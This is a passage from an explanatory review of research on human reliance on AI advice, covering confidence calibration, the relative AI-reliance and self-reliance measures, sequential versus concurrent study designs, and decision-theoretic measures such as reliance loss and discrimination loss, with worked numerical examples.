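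Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions, and the data were about four times as likely if length has no effect on this ability as if it has one. This is a concern for medical and legal advice, where people can easily mistake a long answer for a careful one.

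Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence. They filtered their existing data rather than running a new experiment, keeping only the ratings in which the wording a participant saw happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was at most 65%, and "sure" ones when it was above 75%. Both calibration and discrimination improved for all three models.

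The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new participants. For GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.649 and the ECE averaged 0.203 across all the cut-offs they tried, still better than with default explanations. Another 81 participants saw default multiple-choice explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less certain, and the results were similar.

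The benefit of hedging depends on whether the hedges appear on wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers placed hedges only on an AI system's wrong outputs, and people's acceptance of those outputs fell from 59% to 34%. When the system's own uncertainty determined where the hedges appeared, 13 of the 42 fell on correct outputs. Acceptance of those outputs dropped from 87% to 49%, so misplaced hedges can cause under-reliance.

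*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that showing uncertainty for individual pieces of text made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors.

### Confidence and action

Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study judged each of the model's multiple-choice answers, then answered the question themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one, and the task gave them no way to look one up. A patient who doubts a chatbot's advice about a drug can call a pharmacist, so better calibration could help more in practice than it did in the experiment.

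The confidence people need before acting depends on the stakes, so confidence alone does not determine what they do. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a couple who may move their wedding indoors if the chance of rain is 30%. The researchers tested how people respond to probabilities from a small neural network. In one experiment, 150 online workers saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, closer to financial advice, participants saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay and could revise their decision about the loan.

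Some participants saw the network's raw probabilities, others saw calibrated ones, and a third group saw calibrated probabilities adjusted to offset people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Stated trust did not differ detectably between the groups, but decisions followed the predictions most closely when people saw the adjusted numbers. This closer match does not prove that the decisions were better.

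People's confidence in a chatbot's answer also differs from their confidence in their own final decision. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* measured confidence in the final decision, using workplace scenarios. Average confidence was 63% both when the AI's advice was right and when it was wrong but delivered with high confidence, while accuracy was 53% with the right advice and 40% with the wrong advice. The scenarios also differed between the two cases, so the advice may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

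### Other questions and newer models

With some sets of questions, people can agree with a chatbot's wrong answers more often than its right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. The researchers attribute this pattern to their deliberate choice of questions that most people get wrong. Such questions are useful for studying plausible errors, but they are a poor measure of how well people judge a chatbot in general.

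People's beliefs about which questions are hard for a chatbot may not help them much to judge when to rely on its answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer when it was correct.

Users who have learned how far to trust one model's stated confidence may also misjudge the next model's. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compared eight models on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that includes images, and found that all were overconfident on average. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.1 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and by 59.6 points for the most overconfident model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

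Models can also differ in whether their confidence is too high or too low. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that GPT-4o was overconfident on clinical questions, while GPT-5 was slightly underconfident. Someone who had learned to discount GPT-4o's stated confidence and did the same with GPT-5 would under-rely on it.

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 cases on Indian contract law and asked for a verdict on each, with a confidence score from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2 gave a wrong verdict with a confidence score of at least 9 in 6.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%. The researchers prompted the chatbots to act as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have inflated the confidence scores. They also surveyed 380 law students about their habits and training, but the students did not estimate whether particular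 answers were right, so the study does not measure the students' calibration.

Health research has a similar gap. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) measured how comfortable people felt using AI for health information and how confident they were in deciding when to use it. Neither measure includes answers that could be checked for accuracy and compared with people's confidence.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) varied whether the chatbot's answer was right. Each of 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly saw one answer about plant care, physics or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Across the three topics, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and that of wrong answers at 3.63. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this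 difference corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55.

Participants gave the medical answers lower accuracy ratings than the others. Among those who saw some indication of the chatbot's confidence, however, the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers did not vary detectably by topic. People seem to have been more suspicious of medical answers but no better at spotting the wrong one, although the evidence is weak because there was only one medical question. The researchers assigned high or low confidence to answers regardless of whether they were right, and the assigned level changed the accuracy ratings by 0.15 points, about as much as actual correctness did.

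Ratings from 1 to 5 can't produce a calibration curve, so researchers would need to ask for probabilities in a full test with medical advice. They would also need to explain any confidence figure they showed. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some thought a confidence percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate. One user thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to.

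## Asking for an answer before and after the advice

People can doubt a chatbot's answer and still follow it, so measuring their confidence doesn't show how the advice affected their decision. Many researchers therefore use a sequential design, in which people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterward. A group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany developed a common pair of measures for this design. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues proposed the measures in a workshop paper, *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), and Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues used them in a larger experiment in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023).

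### The two relative measures

An example adapted from the workshop paper shows why the first answer matters. An AI system gives 20 recommendations, 10 right and 10 wrong. A woman working alone gets 10 of the 20 cases right, including eight where the AI is also right. If the task has two options and she never looks at the advice, her answers will still match eight of the right recommendations and eight of the wrong ones. A researcher who has only her final answers would wrongly conclude that she followed 16 recommendations and over-relied on the AI eight times.

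Schemmer and colleagues therefore set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. Four outcomes remain.

| | Switches to the advice | Keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer wrong, advice right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **First answer right, advice wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Each row gives one measure:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the top row in which the person switches to the right advice.
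- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the bottom row in which the person keeps the right first answer.

Both run from 0 to 1, and papers usually abbreviate them to RAIR and RSR.

### Two people who switch equally often

Suppose Carla and David each judge 100 cases with two possible answers. Each initially disagrees with the AI on 70 cases, and the AI is right in 50 of these and wrong in 20. Neither changes an answer that matches the AI's.

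| | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| **Relative AI reliance** | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Switch rate | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average weight on advice | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Dominance strength | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Dominance orientation | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Correct final answers in the 70 disagreements | 43 | 63 |

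Both switch answers 47 times, but David ends up with 20 more correct answers. Three of the older or simpler measures in the table do not reflect this difference. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) compares all the measures.

The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which a person adopts the advice. It does not distinguish good switches from bad ones.

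Weight on advice comes from psychological research on numerical estimates. It is the distance a person moves, divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight on advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

If someone values a car at £8,000, hears £10,000 from an AI system and settles on £9,500, the weight is 0.75. It would be 0.75 whether the car was worth £9,500 or £7,000. When there are only two options, the weight is 1 for a switch and 0 for a refusal, so its average is simply the switch rate. (Campagner and colleagues give these two values the other way round, which fits a related measure, the weight of own estimate.)

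Dominance strength divides the number of changed answers by all recommendations, including those that agreed with the first answer, so it falls when people's first answers match the AI's more often, even if people respond to disagreement exactly as before. Dominance orientation is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by the total number of changes. It distinguishes Carla from David but ignores the advice that people turned down. A person who switched only once in the 70 disagreements, to correct advice, would have a perfect orientation of 1 but a relative AI reliance of 0.02.

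Two groups can agree with an AI's advice about equally often but differ widely in how often they change their answers after seeing it. Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies, including one in which 12 radiologists looked for lesions in knee scans and another in which seven orthopaedists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays. The radiologists' final decisions matched the AI's advice 71% of the time, and the orthopaedists' did so 72% of the time. But the radiologists changed only 6% of their answers after seeing the advice, while the orthopaedists changed 24%. Only about half of the radiologists' changes brought them into line with the AI, so even a count of changed answers can overstate how far people followed it.

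Each relative measure uses only part of the data, which makes it less precise. Carla's relative self-reliance of 0.40 is based on 20 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.64. Campagner and colleagues prefer odds ratios that include all the cases. For wrong advice, their ratio compares how often people give up a right answer with how often they keep one. It equals 1 when the two are equally common, which corresponds to a relative self-reliance of 0.5 (the paper wrongly puts it at 0). The ratio may have better statistical properties, but cases of agreement or of right advice provide little information about how people respond to wrong advice that contradicts them. Researchers need more cases of wrong advice to measure that.

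### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people, recruited through the website Prolific, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Crowd workers had written the fake ones for an earlier project, so the correct answers were known. The AI adviser was a conventional text classifier that was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on only half of those that participants saw. After two practice reviews with feedback, each participant judged 16 reviews, answering before and after seeing the AI's advice. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a fixed payment. Half saw only the AI's verdict, while the others also saw the words that had most influenced it highlighted in the review.

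| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The explanations seem to have reduced under-reliance, though the evidence is borderline (*p* = 0.05). Self-reliance fell slightly, but the change was well within the range of chance (*p* = 0.54). Explanations did not detectably change stated trust. Participants who trusted the AI more switched more readily to both right and wrong advice, as one would expect if trust affects people's willingness to follow advice more than their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

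Participants who saw only the verdict switched to the advice in 30% of cases when it was right and in 28% when it was wrong. They were reluctant to switch at all, so they would have rejected most wrong advice even without recognising it as wrong. It is therefore doubtful that their self-reliance of 72% shows an ability to recognise wrong advice, which is how Schemmer and colleagues read it.

Adding the two measures gives a quick check, because someone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong has a total of 1, whatever the switch rate. The total was 1.01 for participants who saw only the verdict and 1.08 for those who also saw explanations. Carla's is 1.10 and David's is 1.80. The workshop paper compares each measure with 0.5, the score of someone who decides by tossing a coin, which would not reveal the problem.

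Even a total well above 1 does not prove that people can judge advice. They may feel less sure of their wrong first answers than of their right ones, and switch more readily when unsure. They would then reach a high total by recognizing when they were likely to be wrong, without assessing the advice. Confidence ratings taken before the advice can help researchers separate these two abilities.

The result on explanations is now mostly of historical interest because highlighted words have little in common with a chatbot's fluent reasons. Later studies have not settled whether explanations help. In the study by Casolin and colleagues, the explanations with examples that led people to follow more wrong advice also raised relative AI reliance, compared with explanations that only showed influential features. In the used-car study, Mishra and colleagues found that people rejected wrong advice about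 equally often without explanations (40.0%) and with them (37.7%). Researchers still use the measures, however. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), for example, applies the same formulas to another task with genuine and deceptive reviews.

### When rejecting advice costs more than it saves

Carla would have been right more often if she had accepted all of the AI's advice. The AI was right in 50 of the 70 disagreements, but she was right in only 43 after seeing its advice, because she rejected 15 right recommendations and only eight wrong ones. David rejected five right recommendations and 18 wrong ones. In a two-option task, a person improves on the AI only by rejecting more wrong recommendations than right ones.

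Schemmer and colleagues set an even higher standard for appropriate reliance, requiring the final decisions to be more accurate than both the AI alone and the person alone. Neither group in their experiment met it, because accuracy after the advice did not differ detectably from accuracy before it.

How much advice people follow limits how accurate they can be. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if the AI is right with probability *a*, nobody who follows less than 2*a* − 1 of its advice can be more accurate than the AI. If the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, there are only 10 wrong recommendations to reject, so a person who rejects 21 must reject at least 11 right ones and will be less accurate than the AI. People therefore have to follow at least 80% of the advice to match this AI, however good their judgement. If the AI is right in 70 cases, they need to follow only 40%.

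There is no similar limit on following the AI's advice too often. A person who accepts 99 recommendations and rejects one wrong one has still improved on the AI. Under-reliance therefore does more harm as AI systems get better, and measuring only over-reliance will not show this.

People can also beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues consider someone who gets 10 recommendations, seven of them right, and picks seven to follow at random. That person has about an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI. When each participant sees so few cases, researchers should not treat an occasional participant outperforming the AI as evidence of skill.

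### Cases in which the first answer and the advice agree

Excluding cases of initial agreement makes the relative measures cleaner, but it also leaves out a serious kind of harm. Suppose a man thinks his chest pain is indigestion, and a chatbot tells him the same. If he is having a heart attack, the chatbot may have removed the doubt that would have sent him to hospital. Neither measure counts this case, because his initial answer matched the chatbot's advice.

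Campagner and colleagues try to include such cases by asking for confidence before and after the advice. They count it as beneficial if people become more confident when the AI confirms a right answer, or less confident when it confirms a wrong one. This uses information that the relative measures leave out. However, the score mixes changes in people's decisions with changes in their confidence, and a patient who wrongly decides to stay at home doesn't benefit from becoming slightly less confident if he still stays there.

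If there are more than two options, the relative measures also leave out cases in which the first answer and the advice are both wrong but different. A patient who switches from one wrong diagnosis to another has followed bad advice, but the measures count this as neither over-reliance nor under-reliance.

Comparisons between groups also need care, because each person's first answers determine which cases count. A doctor's wrong first answers will mostly come from hard cases, and a lay person's from a mixture of hard and easy ones, so even if both have a relative AI reliance of 0.60, their scores are based on different cases. The same problem arises when researchers train one group before the experiment, since training can change people's first answers as well as their response to advice.

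### How a first answer can change the second

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may stick to an answer once they have given it, and that this could explain why their participants followed so little of the correct advice. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer concurrent designs partly for this reason and partly because many people at work see the AI's recommendation before forming a view.

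*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. The radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. An AI system gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-rays. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it and could then revise them.

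| | Concurrent design | Sequential design |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists in the sequential group followed the AI less when it was wrong, but also when it was right. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 91% in the concurrent group and 90% in the sequential group. The AI alone reached 94%. These accuracy figures cover only the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, because the correct answers were majority votes of 10 to 13 experts, who often disagreed.

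The sequential group hardly used the advice. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and those 70 were about 5% of the diagnoses on which they had disagreed with the AI. Part of the explanation could be that they had already committed to an answer, but a researcher who saw only this group might conclude that radiologists distrust AI.

The strongest evidence that the design matters comes from findings close to the 60% threshold. The AI rates findings at 59% and 61% almost the same, but only the one at 61% gets a flag. The researchers estimated that the flag raised the chance that a radiologist would mark a finding as present by 24 percentage points in the concurrent group and by 11 in the sequential group.

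The effect was much weaker for findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists marked 67% of flagged critical findings as present in the concurrent design and 65% in the sequential one. For other flagged findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. This suggests that experts may rely more on their own reading when the danger is obvious. But Fogliato and colleagues decided on this comparison after seeing the results, and the radiologists knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers.

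The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only 19 participants. The earlier studies of lay people that Fogliato and colleagues cite had mixed results. One found less reliance on wrong advice when people answered first, another found a marginal gain in accuracy, and a third found no difference. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues in which people classified everyday images. Participants who answered first followed less advice and were less accurate.

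The right design depends on the question being studied. A sequential study is a reasonable model of a woman who suspects she has a sinus infection and asks a chatbot to confirm it. But if a tenant asks a chatbot whether an eviction notice is valid because he has no idea, the same design is a poor model, since making him guess first creates an opinion he would not otherwise have had. Researchers could instead give a separate group the same cases without advice and use their answers to estimate what people would have decided alone. This avoids committing people to a first answer, but it shows only how a group would have answered, so the relative measures can no longer be calculated for each person.

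### People who overrate themselves

Relative AI reliance is useful for studying people who ignore good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, Delft University of Technology, 2023) examines whether people do this more often when they overestimate their own ability. The researchers gave 249 people two sets of six logic questions, each with four possible answers. The AI was right on four questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly.

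People who overestimated their score relied less on the AI. The researchers attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overrate their performance. However, the way overestimation was measured may partly explain the link. Participants estimated their score after receiving the advice, so those who rejected good advice would score lower and be more likely to count as overestimating. Asking them to estimate their score before any advice would avoid this.

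Some participants also had a tutorial between the two sets, which showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. It made their estimates of their own performance more accurate. Those who had overrated themselves then seemed to rely on the AI more appropriately, although the overall improvement was not statistically detectable. Those who had underrated themselves relied on it less appropriately than before. Learning how well they had done may have made these people feel superior to the AI, He and colleagues suggest. Telling everyone to be more confident, or less, could therefore help some users and harm others.

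Six questions per set is also very few for these measures. The AI was wrong on only two, so a participant's relative self-reliance in a set could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. It could not be calculated for someone who got both questions wrong at first.

### Advice from several AI systems

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used a sequential design to study what happens when people consult more than one AI system. Each of their 348 participants in Japan made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on 70% of the cases, and a language model wrote their explanations.

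In the main experiment, participants had one, three or five advisers. Those with three predicted income more accurately than those with one (74% against 71%). They were also more accurate about dating, but not detectably more accurate about reoffending. Having five advisers did not improve accuracy further.

The relative measures help show the effect of agreement among the advisers. With three advisers and two options, either all three agree or two outvote one. The researchers counted following the majority as reliance. The last column is the sum of the two measures, as above.

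| Prediction | Advisers | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | All agree | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.11 |
| | Two against one | 0.46 | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| Reoffending | All agree | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| | Two against one | 0.31 | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| Dating | All agree | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| | Two against one | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.02 |

People switched far more often when the advisers agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. The totals stayed close to 1, so there is little sign that people got better at telling which advice was right. The comparison is imperfect because the advisers tended to agree on different cases from the ones they disagreed on. Individual scores also varied widely.

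Participants were more reluctant to switch when predicting reoffending than when predicting income. With a single adviser, their relative AI reliance was 0.36 for reoffending and 0.59 for income, and their relative self-reliance was 0.73 and 0.49. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to the high stakes of criminal justice, which they had reminded participants about. If they are right, the stakes made people keep their own answers more often but did not make them better at judging when to switch, since the two measures add up to almost the same total for each task (1.09 and 1.08). But the tasks differ in other ways, and the predictions had no consequences for any real defendant.

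When all the advisers agreed, they were right more often than the participants were on their own, so following them was usually sensible. The relative measures score each decision by its outcome, so they count a switch to wrong unanimous advice as a mistake even when switching was a good decision.

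## Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Suppose a chatbot's medical answers are right 95% of the time, and a woman who uses it can't tell which ones are wrong. If she follows them all, most of the measures described so far count each wrong one as over-reliance. But she would have done worse by rejecting answers at random, so it is debatable whether she made a mistake. Some researchers therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker, who makes the best possible use of the available information.

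### Grading by outcome or by information

Fok and Weld (2023) distinguish outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance in *In Search of Verifiability*. Outcome grading is the usual practice of checking each decision against the correct answer. Under strategy grading, people rely appropriately if they accept a recommendation whenever the AI is more likely than they are to be right.

Fok and Weld object that under outcome grading, nobody can know whether a decision was appropriate until its outcome is known. A patient who consults the best doctor and has bad luck would count as having relied inappropriately. Identical decisions can also get different grades. A loan officer who agrees with an AI's recommendation to approve two identical applications will be graded right on one and wrong on the other if only one borrower repays.

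Counting errors by outcome can make worse decisions look better. Suppose the woman with the chatbot asks it 100 yes-or-no questions. If she follows every answer, she makes 95 correct decisions and over-relies five times. If she instead rejects 10 answers at random, on average she will over-rely 4.5 times but make only 86 correct decisions. A study that measured only over-reliance would show an improvement.

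The problem is worse when one kind of error does far more harm than the other. A chatbot might send 100 people with chest pain to hospital when 10 of them are having a heart attack. If none of them can tell who is in danger, all 100 should go, but grading by outcome would count 90 of them as having followed wrong advice.

Outcomes are still worth recording. Policymakers who count on a person to catch an AI's errors need to know how many that person catches. The woman in the first example catches none, so it would be a mistake to treat her as a safeguard, even though it may be fair to call her reliance appropriate. Outcomes are also easier to score than strategies, because grading a strategy requires an estimate of how likely the AI and the person were to be right.

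That estimate depends on which information it takes into account, as Fok and Weld acknowledge. They describe several possibilities:

- With only past accuracy to go on, the best strategy is always to defer to whoever has the better record. This can never beat the better of the two.
- The details of the case can show when to make an exception. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often fails there.
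- The recommendation itself can be informative. If an AI system rarely raises false alarms, a doctor can accept its positive results and examine the negative ones more closely.
- An explanation can help if it lets the person verify the answer, as a highlighted path through a maze does. Fok and Weld argue that most explanations do not.

The same decision can therefore be sensible given one set of information and careless given another. Following a wrong dose is reasonable if the woman knows only that the chatbot is usually right, but not if the packet in her hand gives a different dose. If she could also have asked a pharmacist, researchers using strategy grading will not penalize her for failing to ask unless they count asking as one of her options.

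Appropriate reliance by either standard does not guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI system that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right. When it is wrong, they use their own judgement, which is right 80% of the time for Avery and 50% for Blake. Both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, but Avery gets 82% of the images right and Blake gets 55%. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should prefer strategy grading to outcome grading, or drop the term "appropriate reliance" and measure overall performance.

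### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues propose a set of measures for grading people's strategies. They consider only the choice between a person's own answer and the AI's, so only cases where the two differ matter.

Suppose Emma disagrees with an AI system on 100 cases. Each case has two possible answers, so Emma is right whenever the AI is wrong. The AI has an 80% chance of being right in 60 of the cases and a 30% chance in the other 40. Emma cannot tell the two kinds of case apart and follows the AI in 70% of each.

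Her **reliance level** is the share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's answer, which is 0.70 here. For someone who answers before seeing the advice, this is the switch rate from the previous section.

The **rational baseline** is the best score available to someone who must either always follow the AI or never follow it. Always following it gives 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.3 = 60 correct decisions, and never following it gives 40, so the baseline is 60.

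The **rational benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows the AI's chance of being right in each case. She follows the AI in the 60 cases where it is probably right and rejects its advice in the other 40, so she scores 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.7 = 76. Guo and colleagues call her reliance level, 0.60, appropriate. A higher level is over-reliance, and a lower one is under-reliance. Combining the two sets of answers can add at most 16, the difference between the benchmark and the baseline.

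The **mis-reliant rational benchmark** is the best possible score at Emma's reliance level. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 70 times would choose the 60 good cases and 10 of the others. This decision-maker would score 60 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.7 = 72.

Emma's own score is only 54. She gets 42 × 0.8 + 18 × 0.2 = 37.2 from the first kind of case and 28 × 0.3 + 12 × 0.7 = 16.8 from the second. Guo and colleagues divide the gap between her score and the benchmark into two parts:

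reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at her reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline) = (76 − 72) / 16 = 4/16 = 0.25

discrimination loss = (best score at her reliance level − her score) / (benchmark − baseline) = (72 − 54) / 16 = 18/16 ≈ 1.13

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following AI advice too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. Their sum exceeds 1 because Emma does worse than the baseline.

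An advantage of this method is that it measures how much misplaced reliance worsens decisions, as well as how often it occurs. If the AI's chance of being right in the 40 weaker cases were 45% instead of 30%, following it in 10 of them would reduce the number of correct decisions by one instead of four. Researchers can also replace the number of correct decisions with another measure, such as one that penalises a missed heart attack more than an unnecessary trip to hospital.

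However, the two losses are not separate traits that researchers could correct one at a time. The next table shows what happens if Emma still cannot tell the cases apart but changes how often she follows the AI.

| Emma follows | Emma's score | Best score at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 52 | 76 | 0 | 24/16 |
| 70 of 100 | 54 | 72 | 4/16 | 18/16 |
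| 100 of 100 | 60 | 60 | 16/16 | 0 |

At 70, Emma over-relies by the definition above, but cutting back to the "appropriate" level of 60 would make her decisions worse. That level is appropriate only for someone with the ideal decision-maker's knowledge. Emma would do best to follow all the advice. Her discrimination loss would then fall to zero, even though she would be no better at telling good advice from bad, because she would no longer be choosing which advice to follow. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, measures to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

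### Law-school questions and hotel reviews

The distinction can change the conclusions of earlier experiments. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people and an AI system achieve more together than either does alone. In one of the three tasks, participants answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT. The AI system, a small language model, answered 65% of the questions correctly, while people in a pilot study averaged 67%. The researchers chose this close match so that each side could correct the other's mistakes.

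One group of about 100 people worked alone. Four other groups of similar size saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The first of these got no explanation, the second got an argument for the AI's top answer, and the third got arguments for its top two answers. The fourth got the argument for the top answer, and saw the second argument only when the AI was less confident. One of the researchers wrote the arguments with the help of a test-preparation book, because no automatic method produced reasonable ones.

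All the groups with AI advice did better than either people or the AI working alone. But adding explanations did not detectably improve accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. An argument for the AI's preferred answer raised accuracy when that answer was right and lowered accuracy when the answer was wrong. Bansal and colleagues therefore suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI.

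Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT data and found that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the gap between participants' scores and the benchmark was discrimination loss, because they accepted the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting their overall trust in it.

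The small reliance loss is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it measures how much an ideal decision-maker would lose by over-relying. She would make her few extra acceptances where they did the least harm, so slight over-reliance will nearly always produce a small loss. The large discrimination loss is more informative because it shows that people could have done much better at the same follow rate, provided the researchers estimated the benchmark well.

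Another experiment suggests that people can fail to use the information in AI predictions they see. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares how much information different decisions carry about the right answer. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total possible value, people's unaided decisions about 15%, and decisions people made with the AI's help only 30%.

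In other experiments, people can add almost nothing to the AI's accuracy. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each group had 80 participants, and each participant judged 20 reviews. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, while the AI was right 87% of the time.

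| What participants saw | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews as examples | 69.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Every group would have done better by accepting all the verdicts, despite the apparent steady improvement in these figures. Guo and colleagues calculate that even the ideal decision-maker would score only slightly above the AI alone, because people's own answers added so little. They conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the general point that an AI's usefulness as an adviser depends on how much its advice and the person's own information are worth together, not on its accuracy alone.

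Lai and Tan used "trust" for the share of verdicts that participants followed, which is called reliance here. Participants who saw the highlighted words followed 78.7% of the verdicts. Someone who followed that share at random would be right about 71% of the time, and the group was right 72.5% of the time, so it showed little discrimination between right and wrong verdicts. The group's reliance and accuracy imply that it followed about 79% of the right verdicts and 74% of the wrong ones.

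Participants also followed more of the AI's verdicts when the researchers highlighted words at random, and when the researchers falsely told them that the AI was only 50% accurate. Adding that this meant it was right "5 out of 10 times" removed most of the effect of the false statement. An ideal decision-maker would not follow an AI more often after being told that it is no better than a coin toss, even if doing so happened to lead to better decisions.

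Guo and colleagues found that participants who saw the true accuracy statement had less discrimination loss than those who saw the highlighted words. They suggest that the statement helped people recognise when the AI was likely to be better than they were. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the statement was the same for every review and could not have shown which verdicts were wrong. It may instead have led people to reject a verdict only when they had a strong reason.

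### Whose answer did people give up?

To calculate a reliance level, researchers need to know what each person would have answered without the AI. In the published version of their paper, Guo and colleagues assume that people make their own prediction first. But Bansal and colleagues, and Lai and Tan, did not ask participants who received AI advice to answer on their own first. Separate groups worked alone, so Guo and colleagues had to model a participant's own answer as a draw from the answers those groups gave to the same question.

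This can make people seem to rely on the AI when they do not. Suppose 70% of people choose answer B on their own, and the AI also recommends B. For a participant who would have chosen B anyway, there is a 30% chance that the model assigns her a different initial answer. If it does, her final answer counts as following the AI against her own judgement. This could explain some of the over-reliance that Guo and colleagues found in the LSAT data, though it would not affect the participants' actual scores.

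Asking people to answer before they see the advice avoids the problem but may change how they respond to the advice. Guo and colleagues' third re-analysis used an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrest. Participants who answered first had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss.

The framework also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's. On an LSAT question with four options, a participant can reject both and pick a third. If that answer is right, she does better than an ideal decision-maker who could choose only between the first two. Someone advised about a tumour or an eviction has even more alternatives, such as getting a second opinion.

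### Estimating the ideal score

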